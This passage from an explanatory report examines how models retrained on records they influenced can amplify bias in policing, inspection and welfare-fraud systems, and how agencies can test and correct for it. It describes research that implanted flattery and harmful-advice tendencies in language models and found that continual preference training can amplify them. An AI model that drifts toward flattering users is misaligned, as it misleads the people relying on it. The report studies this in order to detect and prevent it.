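The researchers implanted seven traits, though not every trait in every experiment: mystical bliss, a superstitious faith in luck, flattery, hopelessness, cynicism about human nature, pessimism about Nvidia's shares, and a tendency to give harmful advice. In the basic experiment, a model with one of these traits answered questions about everyday dilemmas. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the answers, had that copy answer more questions, and repeated the process. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored each generation's answers to 12 test questions on a scale from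 1 to 100. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points above that of the first model with the trait.

Most traits held steady or faded. With 250 or 1,000 answers per round, the bliss score stayed roughly constant, in some runs for 20 rounds. Traits grew only when the datasets were very small. When the researchers implanted a faith in luck with 24 examples and used 30 or 40 answers per round, it grew until the responses were mostly strings of lucky emojis. With 26 examples, it dropped almost to zero by the sixth round.

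Amplification was also hard to reproduce. The researchers reran amplified cases with new random choices in the sampling and training. The trait amplified again in 43 of 170 reruns when they kept the same first model, but in only one of 170 when they retrained that model too. The second result probably understates how reproducible amplification is, because some retrained models never acquired the trait and so had nothing to amplify. With the first model held fixed, hopelessness grew again in 20 of 30 reruns under the standard method. An agency that happened to start with such a model might see a leaning grow fairly reliably.

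In the experiment most like report-writing, models continued a neutral opening phrase into a free-form document. It covered three of the traits, and only 12 of 270 runs showed amplification. In the clearest cases, the trait grew with 30 documents per round but not with 50. If that pattern holds for larger datasets, amplification would be less likely for an agency, which would probably train on thousands of reports, but Roe and colleagues did not test datasets that large.

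DPO gave a different result. After the first rounds, the chosen answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original. If the researchers also continued training the latest model, some traits grew across a wide range of settings:

| Training method | Each round starts from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating answers | Original model | Traits mostly held steady or faded |
| Imitating documents | Original model | 12 of 270 runs amplified |
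| Imitating documents | Latest model | No clear growth in the one model tested |
| DPO | Original model | Little or no growth in most settings |
| DPO | Latest model | Strong growth for luck and bliss, moderate for cynicism, very little for harmful advice |

The table suggests that a trait grows when training continues from the latest model and the preferences point the same way every time. Continuing from the latest model is not enough by itself. Roe and colleagues explain the difference by noting that each imitation loses part of the trait, while continual DPO keeps pushing the model further from the original. Growth under DPO also damaged the text less, so users might be slower to notice it, although sentences became much shorter.

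The researchers created that steady push by always marking the newer model's answer as better. The results show what happens if users consistently prefer a trait, but not whether users have such a preference. The researchers consider flattery a natural candidate because people may prefer an assistant that agrees with them.

### Why the results differ

Research on how languages change may explain why GPT-2's slant grew while most of the implanted traits did not. In *iterated learning*, each person learns a language from the previous learner's speech and then teaches it to the next. If every learner combines what they hear with the same prior expectations, the language drifts towards those expectations, whatever the first speaker said. Ren, Guo and colleagues applied this theory to language models in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*. On this account, repeated self-training strengthens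 the leanings a model already had.

Repeated fine-tuning can make a phrase spread or disappear, depending on how often the original LLM used it. In an invented example, human officers write "furtive movement" in 10 per cent of reports, while an LLM that has not been fine-tuned uses it in 30 per cent. Each round fine-tunes the original LLM afresh, and the new rate is four-fifths of the rate in the training reports plus one-fifth of the original LLM's rate. If the first round uses human reports and every later round uses only the previous model's reports, the rate rises from 10 to 14 per cent, then to 17, reaches 23 after five rounds and eventually approaches 30. If the original LLM never used the phrase, the rate would fall towards zero instead. If half the training reports in every round were human-written, the rate for the LLM that started at 30 per cent would settle at about 17 per cent.

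GPT-2 was like the first LLM in this example, because before any fine-tuning it wrote right-leaning articles 46.8 per cent of the time and left-leaning ones only about 5 per cent. Most of the traits that Roe and colleagues implanted were foreign to the original models, so drift would tend to remove them. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the two experiments also differed in the models, the amount of data and how the text was generated. If it is right, an agency should worry less about quirks it adds by accident than about leanings in the commercial model it buys, such as the associations with African American English mentioned earlier.

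In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested predictions from iterated learning on two models with 7 billion parameters. Each of ten rounds started again from the original model and used up to 50,000 passages. Rare forms disappeared before common ones. A measure of how consistently sentences with similar meanings shared a similar structure rose to 0.47 by the third round, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Keeping the 70 per cent of passages that a larger model rated best in each round, on tests such as whether a reader could recover the facts, prevented this decline, but keeping a random 70 per cent did not. Starting again from the original model evidently does not stop deterioration that passes through the text.

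### Changing the mix of cases as well

Another experiment comes closer to an agency's situation because it changed both who wrote the text and which prompts entered the data. In *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) had models continue news articles. They treated left-leaning articles as the disadvantaged group and cut their share of the prompts from 40 to 22 per cent over three rounds. This imitated users who leave a service that works badly for them.

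With Llama 3.1 8B, a model released by Meta, the share of right-leaning continuations started at 55.9 per cent. After three rounds it was:

| Text used for training | Continuing from the latest model | Starting again from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the model | 71.4% | 64.9% |
| Written by people | 59.8% | 60.9% |

The increase was modest with human-written text, which shows the effect of the changing mix without self-training. It was larger with model-written text, especially when training continued from the latest model. But continuing from the latest model produced no clear growth in the document experiment by Roe and colleagues, so whether continual imitation is safe remains unsettled.

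The evidence that the changing mix speeds up the loop is weaker. In tests on Llama 2 7B, an older model, the right-leaning share reached 74.0 per cent when the mix changed and 70.6 per cent when the researchers reused the same prompts throughout. But it reached 74.6 per cent when they used new prompts and kept the mix fixed, so the new prompts may explain the difference, rather than the mix's shift towards one side.

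The researchers also tried DPO, preferring the more clearly written answer in each pair. The right-leaning share fell from 63.1 to 61.3 per cent when training continued from the latest model. Whether continual preference training amplifies a leaning therefore depends on the criterion used to choose the better answers.

In a separate test on math problems, the gap in accuracy between easy and hard problems shrank as the models trained on their own answers, but overall accuracy also fell. An agency that monitored only the gap between two groups could mistake a general decline for progress.

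### Loops through text and loops through case selection

In these experiments, the feedback comes mostly through text that one model writes and its successor is trained on. In an agency, feedback can also come through case selection, where the model influences which cases staff examine and therefore which facts they record. A housing inspectorate, for example, has no inspection results for buildings it did not inspect. Even the experiment that changed the mix of prompts did not reproduce this, because the researchers reduced the share of left-leaning prompts on a fixed schedule, whatever the model wrote, and the model could answer every prompt they chose.

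Lossy imitation does not fix a feedback loop that operates through case selection. The inspectorate in the earlier example, which sent every inspector to tenants in group A, would still record violations only in that group, even if inspectors wrote every record in their own words and each new model started from the original LLM. The urn model of policing has the same runaway feedback, although only its records carry over from one day to the next.

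Ranking complaints by score can also preserve the effect of a bias that shrinks with each round of fine-tuning. Suppose an LLM scores complaints from group A 10 points higher than equally serious ones from group B, and each round halves the gap. After three rounds the gap is only 1.25 points, but if the complaints are otherwise alike and inspectors work strictly down the list, they still visit everyone in group A first.

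The guarantee that Taori and Hashimoto proved does not cover this situation either. It assumes that the model does not affect the mix of new cases, and that people keep labelling cases drawn from that mix. This is reasonable for automatically tagged holiday photographs, since the tags may have little effect on which pictures people take, but not when a model selects which tax returns an auditor opens.

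*LLM Biases* (Han, Hu and Zhang, 2026) uses theory to study selection loops in models built like LLMs that recommend products or videos and then retrain on the resulting clicks and purchases. As more users follow the suggestions, the recommendations can concentrate on fewer items, and the less popular ones can disappear first. The parallel with enforcement is imperfect, because a shopper can still search for a product the system did not recommend.

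The low rate of amplification in the document experiment is therefore useful evidence about a tool that only drafts reports, but it is little evidence about one that ranks cases. If an agency uses an LLM for both, an unchanged writing style is no sign that the choice of cases is stable.

### Officers' edits as preferences

Preference training matters for drafting tools because officers' everyday choices could supply the preference pairs. If an officer edits a draft, a company could treat the signed report as the chosen answer and the original draft as the rejected one. Axon's planned method for learning rules about style also compares drafts with finished reports, though it does not use DPO.

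This is an analogy that researchers have not yet tested on police reports, and training on edited reports could either reinforce the tool's patterns or weaken them. In the experiments by Roe and colleagues, the chosen answer always came from the latest model, whereas an edited report is partly the officer's work. Training on edits should therefore push the tool away from the patterns that officers correct. If most officers changed "fled" to "walked away" when the video showed a man walking, later drafts would probably use "fled" less often.

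The risk is greater when officers accept drafts unchanged. A company might offer two drafts and record which one the officer signs, or mark each accepted draft as better than an older model's version. The second design closely resembles the one that amplified traits in the laboratory. If officers tended to choose the draft that made a stop sound better justified, continual DPO could make later drafts more confident about the grounds for stops, even when the evidence had not changed. The result with pairs chosen for clarity suggests that this need not happen if officers choose drafts for other reasons. At the end of a shift, they may choose whichever draft takes the least time to approve.

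### Training choices

Starting each update from the original model is the best-supported precaution. It mostly stopped the growth under DPO and reduced it in the Llama 3.1 news experiment. But the new model loses what earlier versions learned unless the agency still has the training data, and Wang, Cai and colleagues note that expired licences or deletion requests can make keeping that data impossible. Starting from the original model also doesn't help much if the training set consists mainly of reports written by earlier versions.

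Agencies should therefore also keep human-written records in every round. Records from before the drafting tool arrived are a good source because they are known to be human-written, but they will slowly go out of date. Newer reports need reliable labels showing whether a person wrote them. Even a report that an officer typed without help may describe a stop that a model suggested. Such a report can still help preserve natural wording, but it is a model-influenced record of where offences occur.

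Continually updating a model on preferences requires tighter limits than training it by imitation. Roe and colleagues recommend restricting the number of consecutive DPO rounds and tracking undesirable traits that users may rate highly. For a police tool, these might include unwarranted certainty or phrases that justify a search. An agency could also ask reviewers to choose the draft that better matches the video, without telling them which model version produced each one, instead of relying on which draft the officer accepted.

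How a model generates labels matters too. Suppose each of 100 incident logs has a 30 per cent chance of involving homelessness, and the model estimates this correctly. If the agency saves the most probable label for each log, it will record no cases, although the expected number is 30. Drawing each label at random, with a 30 per cent chance of recording homelessness, would give about the right total but would attach false statements to individual people. The agency could instead save the 30 per cent estimate and train the next model on that, which would keep the uncertainty in the data.

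## Testing a system for self-reinforcement

Careful training can slow a feedback loop, but an agency still has to test whether its own system has one. It can log how each record arose, compare hit rates, retrain without the records that a model influenced, and simulate future rounds of retraining. If the system uses an LLM, the agency can also change single details in a case file and see whether the output changes. The log comes first because the other tests on the agency's records depend on it. A high accuracy score on those records cannot replace any of these tests.

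### Why accuracy on the agency's records proves little

To measure accuracy, an agency usually sets some records aside during training, has the model predict their outcomes and counts how many predictions match. But if an earlier model influenced which cases staff examined or how they labelled them, it also influenced the recorded outcomes used to test the new model.

The housing inspectorate that coded uninspected complaints as "no violation" had this problem. Another year of records coded the same way would again show violation rates of about 7 per cent for group A and 3 per cent for group B. The model would therefore look accurate for both groups, although their true rates were equal. For this reason, *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on performative prediction, counts a system as having a feedback loop if earlier predictions affect its validation data, even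 if they do not affect its training data.

Researchers who study online abuse encountered circular evaluation with Perspective API, a free tool from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores comments for "toxicity" and will close at the end of 2026. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the tool. Researchers had labelled text with its scores, trained models on those labels and graded the models with the same tool. Some developers also used it to remove "toxic" text before training language models. Perspective flagged African American English too often, so a model that copied this mistake could get a better grade than one that avoided it.

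Jigsaw also retrained the tool without telling most users. When other researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49 per cent. An agency that labelled its records with one release of an LLM and checked them with the next could mistake a software update for a change in offending. Hartmann and colleagues did not measure whether the errors grew from one model to the next, so they provide stronger evidence of circular grading than of compounding bias.

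Even with reliable outcome data, a test of accuracy can mislead, because acting on a prediction can make it come true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that reserves radiotherapy for the cancer patients whom a model expects to live longest. These patients have slow-growing tumours, but radiotherapy works better on fast-growing ones. The patients who lose the treatment die sooner, so the model becomes better at telling long survivors from short ones. The paper's proof covers a simple case, in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature and the hospital previously treated everyone or no one. Similarly, the deputies' checks in Pasco County could have made the system there look accurate by uncovering minor offences among the people it flagged.

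Measured accuracy can also fall when a model is useful. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* simulated clinicians who acted on a model's warnings and prevented some of the bad outcomes. The model's measured accuracy dropped sharply, although the model had not changed. A burglary forecast would likewise look wrong if it brought a patrol that prevented the burglary.

### Log where each record came from

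An agency cannot reconstruct a record's history from the model it trained. As Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Data Trail*, explain in a survey of 95 publications, a language model's parameters do not link back to its training data. The agency therefore has to log the history when staff create the record. A useful log would include:

- what led to the examination, such as a phone call, an officer's decision, a model's score or a random draw
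- the model's version and output, and whether the official saw that output before deciding
- who or what assigned each label
- who or what wrote the text, with any AI draft kept beside the signed version

The log can show what an official saw, but not whether it influenced her decision. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) points out that hospitals often cannot tell how much a risk score influenced a decision to operate. It is safer to count a record as model-influenced whenever the official saw the output before deciding, even if she says she ignored it. This will misclassify some independent decisions, but counting influenced decisions as independent would hide the feedback loop.

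Officers also may not know that a model was involved. A deputy who stops a car after a "whisper" tip cannot log the use of an algorithm that the Border Patrol never mentioned, so the agency that sent the tip has to make the entry. Records from before the log began should be labeled "unknown", not "human".

### Compare hit rates

A hit rate is the share of examined cases in which staff find an offence. The agency compares the hit rate among cases the model chose with the rate among cases chosen another way, ideally at random. It should make this comparison separately for each district or group, and repeat it over time.

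Suppose a model raises North's share of inspections from 50 to 70 per cent over two years. If the hit rate among randomly chosen cases in North has risen from 10 to 15 per cent while South's has stayed at 10, the model may be following a real change. If both rates have stayed at 10 per cent, North's extra records come from the extra inspections.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) makes a comparison of this kind. It uses a model to flag possible fraud in requests for advances, which are early payments to people claiming the benefit Universal Credit. Staff review the flagged requests along with a random control sample, without seeing the scores or being told which requests the model flagged. In the year to March 2025, they confirmed fraud 2.9 times as often in flagged requests as in the control sample, according to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025).

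DWP says the sample combines low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions". It must mean that it sampled both at the same rate, because flagged requests could not have more than twice the hit rate of a half-and-half mix.

The comparison is good evidence that the model does better than chance overall, but it does not rule out a loop that affects one group. The detailed figures give some reason for concern. The table compares each age group with claimants aged 35 to 44, and non-UK nationals with UK nationals. It leaves out people over 65, who made only 0.1 per cent of requests. The last column is the product of the other two and gives the relative number of confirmed frauds per request.

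| Group | How often the model flagged a request | How often staff confirmed a flag | Confirmed frauds per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 2.02 |
| Aged 25–34 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.38 |
| Aged 45–54 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.16 |
| Aged 55–65 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 1.62 |
| Non-UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.20 |

The model flagged people aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as the comparison group, but staff confirmed those flags only a little over half as often, so the model probably overestimates this group's risk. If DWP retrained the model with every unflagged request coded as not fraudulent, the data would contain 1.62 times as many frauds per request for this group as for the comparison group, and the new model could also overestimate the group's risk. DWP plans to retrain the model to reduce such disparities. Its success could depend on how it codes the requests nobody reviewed,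 and it withholds the details of its training data.

A low hit rate does not prove that a model overestimates a group's risk, because the group might have many requests just above the cut-off and few far above it. The hit rate also depends on what counts as a hit. DWP counts a fraud as confirmed when a caseworker refuses the payment, so its count could include honest people who lacked the right documents. In a letter to a parliamentary committee in December 2025, DWP said it had no "formal random enquiry programme" to measure the exact share of fraudulent requests.

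Comparison cases can mislead if officers choose them on a hunch, because the result then depends on the officers' skill and bias as well as the model's. Outsiders may not be able to make the comparison. Sweden's Social Insurance Agency, for example, refused to tell Lighthouse Reports (2024), an investigative newsroom, whether it had trained its fraud models on random samples.

### Retrain without the model-influenced records

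Once an agency has a log, it can train one version of the model on all its records and another on only the records that no model influenced. Both versions then rank the same new cases. The agency counts how many cases appear in both top 100s and compares each district's share of the two lists.

The second version, trained without the model-influenced records, has less training data, which can change the ranking by itself. To check for this, the agency can train a third version after removing the same number of records at random. Suppose the first two versions share 70 of their top 100 cases. If the third version shares 95 with the first, the model-influenced records explain most of the difference between the first two. If it shares 72, most of the difference comes from having fewer records. Fine-tuning an LLM can give different results each time, so the agency should train each version several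 times. It can also test each feedback route separately, for instance by replacing the LLM's labels with human ones without changing how cases are selected.

Medical researchers have studied how retraining a model on records it has influenced can introduce bias. Scotland's health service uses a system called SPARRA to predict emergency hospital admissions. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* notes that GPs could already see scores from version 3 while version 4 was being prepared. If a GP acts on a high score and keeps a patient out of hospital, the new data make that patient look low-risk. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) warns against retraining on such data without accounting for the intervention. In enforcement, the new data can make risk look either too low or too high, because a patrol may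 prevent one offence and uncover another.

A large change in the rankings shows that the influenced records matter, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. If a model sent inspectors to a landlord whose boilers were failing, removing the inspectors' reports would remove a valid warning. After years of using the model, the agency may also have few uninfluenced records left, and those may come from unusual cases, such as emergencies that staff attended before any model had scored them.

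*Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) proposes keeping a group of people for whom nobody calculates a score, and updating the model on their data. It advises erring toward a larger group, because the harm from a poor model can rise quickly when the group is small. If a hospital picks the group at random, comparing it with everyone else also shows the effect of using the scores, as in a clinical trial. But people in the group lose any benefit the scores bring.

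An agency could similarly hold out some districts from scoring, but it would learn less than a hospital does. A hospital finds out which unscored patients have an emergency admission. The records from held-out districts, however, would still have selective labels, because an agency records violations only where it looks for them.

### Simulate several rounds of retraining

The first three tests use data the agency already has, while a simulation can give warning of a loop before it develops. The agency creates artificial cases with known offence rates and lets the system select which to examine. The agency then adds only what staff would have found to the training data, retrains the model and repeats the process. It should start some runs from its real records, some from equal records and some with the districts' records swapped. The code Ensign and colleagues published for their urn simulations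 is a simple starting point.

To test an LLM that ranks case files, the agency could instead use old files with known outcomes. It would hide the outcomes, have the LLM pick files, reveal the outcomes of those files, fine-tune the LLM on them, and repeat. This keeps the language realistic, but it covers only cases that staff once chose to examine.

If different starting records lead to different final allocations, where the agency looks depends on its history. Identical final allocations can still be skewed. In the urn model with offence rates of 10 and 11 per cent, every patrol ends up in the same area whatever the starting records, although the rates are nearly equal. The agency therefore also has to compare the final allocation with the true rates used in the simulation.

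*FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that automates such tests and shows which assumptions matter most. In the policing example, a model like PredPol's picked 50 hot spots a day using synthetic crimes. The researchers tried 105 set-ups in 2,304 runs, varying the chance that police would discover a crime inside and outside the hot spots and how far each hot spot's effect reached. They measured unfairness as the average gap between districts in the relative number of predicted hot spots. It rose from 0.7 per cent at the start to 21.5 per cent at the end.

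The discovery rate outside the hot spots explained 69 per cent of the variation in how much unfairness grew, and the rate inside them about 5 per cent. Part of this difference arises because She and colleagues varied the outside rate from 20 to 50 per cent but the inside rate only from 80 to 100 per cent. Even so, an agency short of time should first find out how many offences it hears about in places it is not watching.

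She and colleagues did not check their results against a real police force. They note that their findings agree with those of Ensign and colleagues, but the agreement adds little support because both simulations leave out deterrence.

Semsar and colleagues expected that a longer simulation might change which system distributed police most evenly in Baltimore, so a test should also cover more retraining cycles than the agency plans to run before its next review. This can take a lot of computing. The full policing example took about 119 hours, although 35 selected set-ups ranked the factors in the same order in a third of the time.

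If an LLM only labels or drafts records, the agency can run a simpler check after each retraining by comparing how often a label or phrase appears in the output and in the training data. Taori and Hashimoto proved a limit on bias that depends on these frequencies staying close from one round to the next.

### Change one detail in a case file

An LLM may respond to details that should not matter. To test for this, the agency copies a case file, changes only a name, a dialect or a district, and compares the two outputs. It also has to run the unchanged file many times. If a new name changes the urgency rating in 8 per cent of files, but repeating the same query changes it in 7 per cent, most of the apparent bias is instability. That instability is still a problem if staff see only one answer.

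The most detailed example for policing is *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which used 15 pairs of emergency calls, five each for religious appearance, gender and race. In the religion and race pairs, one caller mentioned Islamic dress, a Muslim name or a Black suspect, and the other gave no such description. The gender pairs changed a man to a woman. Eleven LLMs rated the calls on a five-level scale, from no police response to an immediate specialised one. Each model rated every call 30 times in English and 30 times in Mandarin, for a total of 19,800 ratings.

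In the six pairs about violence in progress, such as a stabbing or a street fight, the changed detail moved the rating by an average of 0.015 levels. In the nine more ambiguous pairs, such as a man loitering near a monument, the average was 0.207. All 34 results that moved by at least half a level came from ambiguous calls. An agency that tested only clear emergencies would have missed nearly all of the bias.

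The direction of the effect also varied. Signs that a man was Muslim raised the urgency of a call about an abandoned bag by an average of 0.39 levels in English, but lowered the urgency of a call about loitering near a monument by 0.23. When a caller reported being followed home, describing the suspect as a Black man lowered the urgency by 0.22 levels. This contrasts with the earlier research in which models were more likely to convict speakers of African American English. A test that states a person's race might therefore miss a bias that a test using dialect would reveal.

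Results also depended on the language and the model. The average effect of gender was about twice as large in Mandarin as in English, while the effect of race was about half as large. Across all the calls, the average shift ranged from 0.03 levels for Llama 4 Maverick to 0.27 for DeepSeek V3.2. Finding little or no shift in one model and language is therefore weak evidence about other models or languages.

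Guey and colleagues used settings that remove most of the randomness from an LLM's answers. They varied the calls by adding ten pairs of opening and closing phrases, using each pair about three times. The 30 runs are therefore closer to ten independent measurements, and the tests probably overstate the statistical significance of individual results. This hardly affects the contrast between clear and ambiguous calls, because that contrast is so large.

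The audit measures bias at one moment. It does not show whether that bias compounds, because no officers acted on the ratings and nobody retrained a model on the resulting enforcement records. An agency could test for compounding by running the same pairs on every new version of its model and checking whether the gaps grow.

Changing one field can also miss bias that works through other fields. DWP assured the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA, 2026), which oversees the rights of EU citizens in the UK, that nationality is not a risk factor in its advances model. A test that changed only the recorded nationality would presumably find no effect. Yet the model flagged non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, so other details in their requests must have raised their scores. The agency therefore has to compare results for real groups as well as for edited files.

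### Warning signs

Many signs of a feedback loop can have other causes, and retraining too soon can make the actual cause harder to find. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* advises hospitals to look first for simpler faults, such as a change in medical coding. An enforcement agency should check for new recording rules before it treats a jump in the data as feedback or as a real rise in offences.

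| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | How to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| One district's share of records keeps growing | Offences there really have risen | Compare hit rates among randomly chosen cases over time |
| An offence category suddenly jumps | The recording rules changed | Use the log to date the change, then recode a sample of older cases under the new rules |
| Accuracy improves with every retraining | The model has learned something useful | Measure accuracy on cases that no model chose or labelled |
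| Rankings change when model-influenced records are removed | The training set is smaller | Remove the same number of records at random |
| Simulated districts drift apart | The simulation gave them different offence rates | Run it again with equal rates and with the starting records swapped |
| A new name changes an LLM's rating | The LLM gives unstable answers | Run the unchanged file repeatedly |

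## Correcting the training data with outside sources and weights

If the tests reveal a loop, the agency can correct its data before retraining the model. It can add outside data, such as calls from the public or surveys, which can reveal offences in places where staff never looked. It can also change the weight given to each of its own records, so that a heavily patrolled district no longer dominates the training data. Reweighting requires a log of how staff came to examine each case.

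### Reports from the public

FRA advises agencies to keep a "clean" source of fresh data that the model's predictions do not influence, such as crime reports from the public. In its simulation, these reports dampened the loop when reporting rates were equal but could misdirect patrols when the rates were very unequal. The dampening was also weaker when residents reported most in the district with more crime.

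The most detailed study of unequal crime reporting is *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021), which simulates crime in Bogotá. It uses a chamber of commerce survey of about 10,000 people, who were asked whether they had been victims of crime in the first half of 2014 and whether they had told the police. Across districts, 5 to 18 per cent had been victims, and 13 to 33 per cent of those victims had reported the crime.

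The researchers generated six years of artificial crimes from these rates and marked some of them as reported. They trained a model much like PredPol's on about four years of the reported crimes. On each of the next 189 days, the model picked as hot spots the 50 one-kilometre squares with the highest forecasts.

Usaquén had the highest crime rate of the 19 districts and the lowest reporting rate. On average, the model gave it 20.4 per cent of the hot spots it should have had, while Kennedy, where residents reported more, got 126.1 per cent. The last column of the table shows how much true crime a square needed, on average, before the model picked it. Because the simulation used a fortieth of the real population, only the ratios matter.

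| District | Residents who were victims | Victims who reported | True crimes per day needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafael Uribe Uribe | 12% | 15% | 0.73 |
| Usaquén | 18% | 13% | 0.62 |
| Puente Aranda | 14% | 32% | 0.32 |
| Kennedy | 13% | 28% | 0.27 |

A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy to be predicted as a hot spot. When the researchers trained the same model on all crimes, including unreported ones, the threshold was about 0.5 in every district that regularly had hot spots. A simple moving average of past crimes made much the same errors as the PredPol-like model, so switching algorithms would probably not help.

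As Semsar and colleagues note, the study did not simulate patrols that discover further crimes. It shows that reports from the public can introduce error into a model without a feedback loop, but not whether a feedback loop would make that error grow.

### Victim surveys

A victim survey can show how much crime goes unreported. Akpinar and colleagues tried to correct the Bogotá forecasts by dividing each square's forecast by its district's reporting rate. Most of the districts they examined then had about the right number of predicted hot spots, but often in the wrong squares. Dividing by one rate raises every forecast in a district by the same factor, even though a larger share of crime goes unreported in some squares than in others. A full correction would require a separate survey in each of hundreds of small areas.

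Even a district's reporting rate can be quite uncertain. If the survey covered the 19 districts evenly, it reached about 530 people in Usaquén, of whom about 95 had been victims and 12 had told the police. With so few cases, the true reporting rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 21 per cent. A rate of 7 per cent would make the corrected estimate of crime three times as high as a rate of 21 per cent would.

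Police may also fail to record a crime that a victim reports. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) separates the victim's decision to report from the police's decision to record, and cites research from Kensington, where police tended to reject complaints from white working-class residents. If victims report 50 of 100 crimes and the police record 30 of those, dividing the 30 recorded crimes by the survey's 50 per cent reporting rate gives an estimate of only 60.

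Reporting rates also differ between offences. Akpinar and colleagues cite figures showing that victims in the United States report 63 per cent of robberies but only 38 per cent of simple assaults. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) adds that reporting varies over time as well as between places, so an agency that keeps using an old survey may correct for a difference that no longer exists.

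An agency could instead show officers the reporting rates and let them make the adjustment. The draft paper *Mislearning from Selected Crime Data* (González, De Martini and colleagues, 2026) tested this with captains in Colombia's national police. The captains saw the number of reports from two fictitious neighbourhoods and the share of crimes that residents report in each, and had to say which had more crime. For example, 120 reports at a reporting rate of 75 per cent imply 160 crimes, while 100 reports at 50 per cent imply 200.

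The captains chose correctly 77 per cent of the time when the neighbourhood with more reports also had more crime, but 41 per cent when it did not. When they had to ask for the reporting rates, 36 per cent did not look at them. An earlier draft, *Police Officers Neglect Data Selection in Crime Predictions* (2025), gives the number of captains as 182 and describes an algorithm that adjusted for reporting rates for them. The algorithm did not improve their predictions on average, because the captains who ignored reporting rates also overrode its recommendations. A police force could therefore correct its model and still send patrols where the raw counts are highest.

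### Health surveys and other agencies' records

Health surveys, like the one Lum and Isaac used for Oakland, can measure some offences without any contact with the police. They work only for offences that people will admit to in confidence, which excludes most burglary and fraud. They also record where people live rather than where they offend.

Records from hospitals and social services can reveal violence that victims never reported to the police, but these agencies also see only some cases. *Changing contribution of a shared neighbourhood pattern* (2026) uses records of violence against women and girls in Medellín, Colombia. Municipal family offices supplied 60 to 71 per cent of the reports of non-sexual violence each year but almost none of the reports of sexual violence, which came from health institutions. A police force that obtained only the family offices' records would see almost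 no sexual violence in any neighbourhood.

If no outside source is available, an agency can look for signs of unequal reporting in its own data. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes comparing the records of similar areas, even when they are far apart. An area with far fewer recorded crimes than similar ones is worth investigating, but the gap does not measure unreported crime, because the area may be safer.

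### Discarding records from heavily patrolled areas

Ensign and colleagues found a way to correct discovered incidents without outside data. In their urn model, let x be the chance that the officer visits area A, and let p and q be the chances of finding an offence on a visit to A and B respectively. Each day then adds, on average, xp red balls for A and (1 − x)q black balls for B.

Their correction adds one step. When the officer finds an offence, the force draws a second ball from the urn and keeps the new record only if that ball is the other colour. A record from A survives with probability 1 − x, and a record from B with probability x. The average additions become:

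- red: x × p × (1 − x)
- black: (1 − x) × q × x

Both expressions contain the factor x(1 − x), which cancels out of their ratio, so new balls arrive in the ratio p to q. With crime rates of 10 and 11 per cent, B's share of patrols now settles at about 52 per cent instead of rising to 100 per cent.

In the earlier example of North and South, North received 80 per cent of the patrols and had 8 records in one week, while South had 2. The rule keeps a fifth of North's records and four-fifths of South's, which leaves an average of 1.6 in each. The districts now look equal, as they should, but the agency has thrown away about two-thirds of its data.

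Ensign and colleagues tested the correction rule on the version of PredPol that Lum and Isaac had used, with Oakland data for the two areas with the most recorded drug incidents. Dividing patrols in proportion to estimated drug use would have sent 56.7 per cent of them to the first area. Without the correction, that area's share varied widely between runs and did not settle at that figure, whereas the corrected share still fluctuated, but around 56.7 per cent. The correction filters only the data that go into the software, so a police force could apply it without access to the vendor's code.

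Reported incidents do not need this correction, because they arrive from both areas wherever the officer is. Ensign and colleagues still give extra weight to reports from the area the officer did not visit, which slightly overcorrects when combined with discarding. With true rates of 0.6 and 0.4 and equal weights on reported and discovered incidents, A would get about 58 per cent of patrols, rather than the exact 60 per cent it would get without the extra weight on reports.

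The rule assumes that officers are sent to areas at random, whereas PredPol gave police forces a fixed list of top-ranked squares. A police force that tracks its cars could instead compare the number of crimes found per hour of patrol, but this works only if officers find as much in their tenth hour on a street as in their first. Neither method corrects for officers who search more aggressively in one area. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail if the recorded rates do not match true crime rates.

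### Inverse-probability weighting

An agency can instead keep every record and weight it by 1 divided by the chance that staff would examine the case. This is *inverse-probability weighting*, which survey statisticians call the Horvitz–Thompson method. North's 8 records then count as 8/0.8 = 10, and South's 2 count as 2/0.2 = 10. Discarding records has the same effect on average, because the chances of keeping a record, 1 − x and x, are in the same proportion as the weights 1/x and 1/(1 − x).

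The method also works for the housing inspectorate that examined 70 of 100 complaints from group A and 30 of 100 from group B, and found 7 violations in group A and 3 in group B. The estimates are 7/0.7 = 10 for group A and 3/0.3 = 10 for group B, which match the true numbers. When the inspectorate trains a model, each inspected complaint from group A gets a weight of about 1.4 and each one from group B a weight of about 3.3. The weights restore the original mix of complaints, so that group B makes up half of the weighted training data instead of 30 per cent. They do not change either group's violation rate, which is already 10 per cent among inspected complaints.

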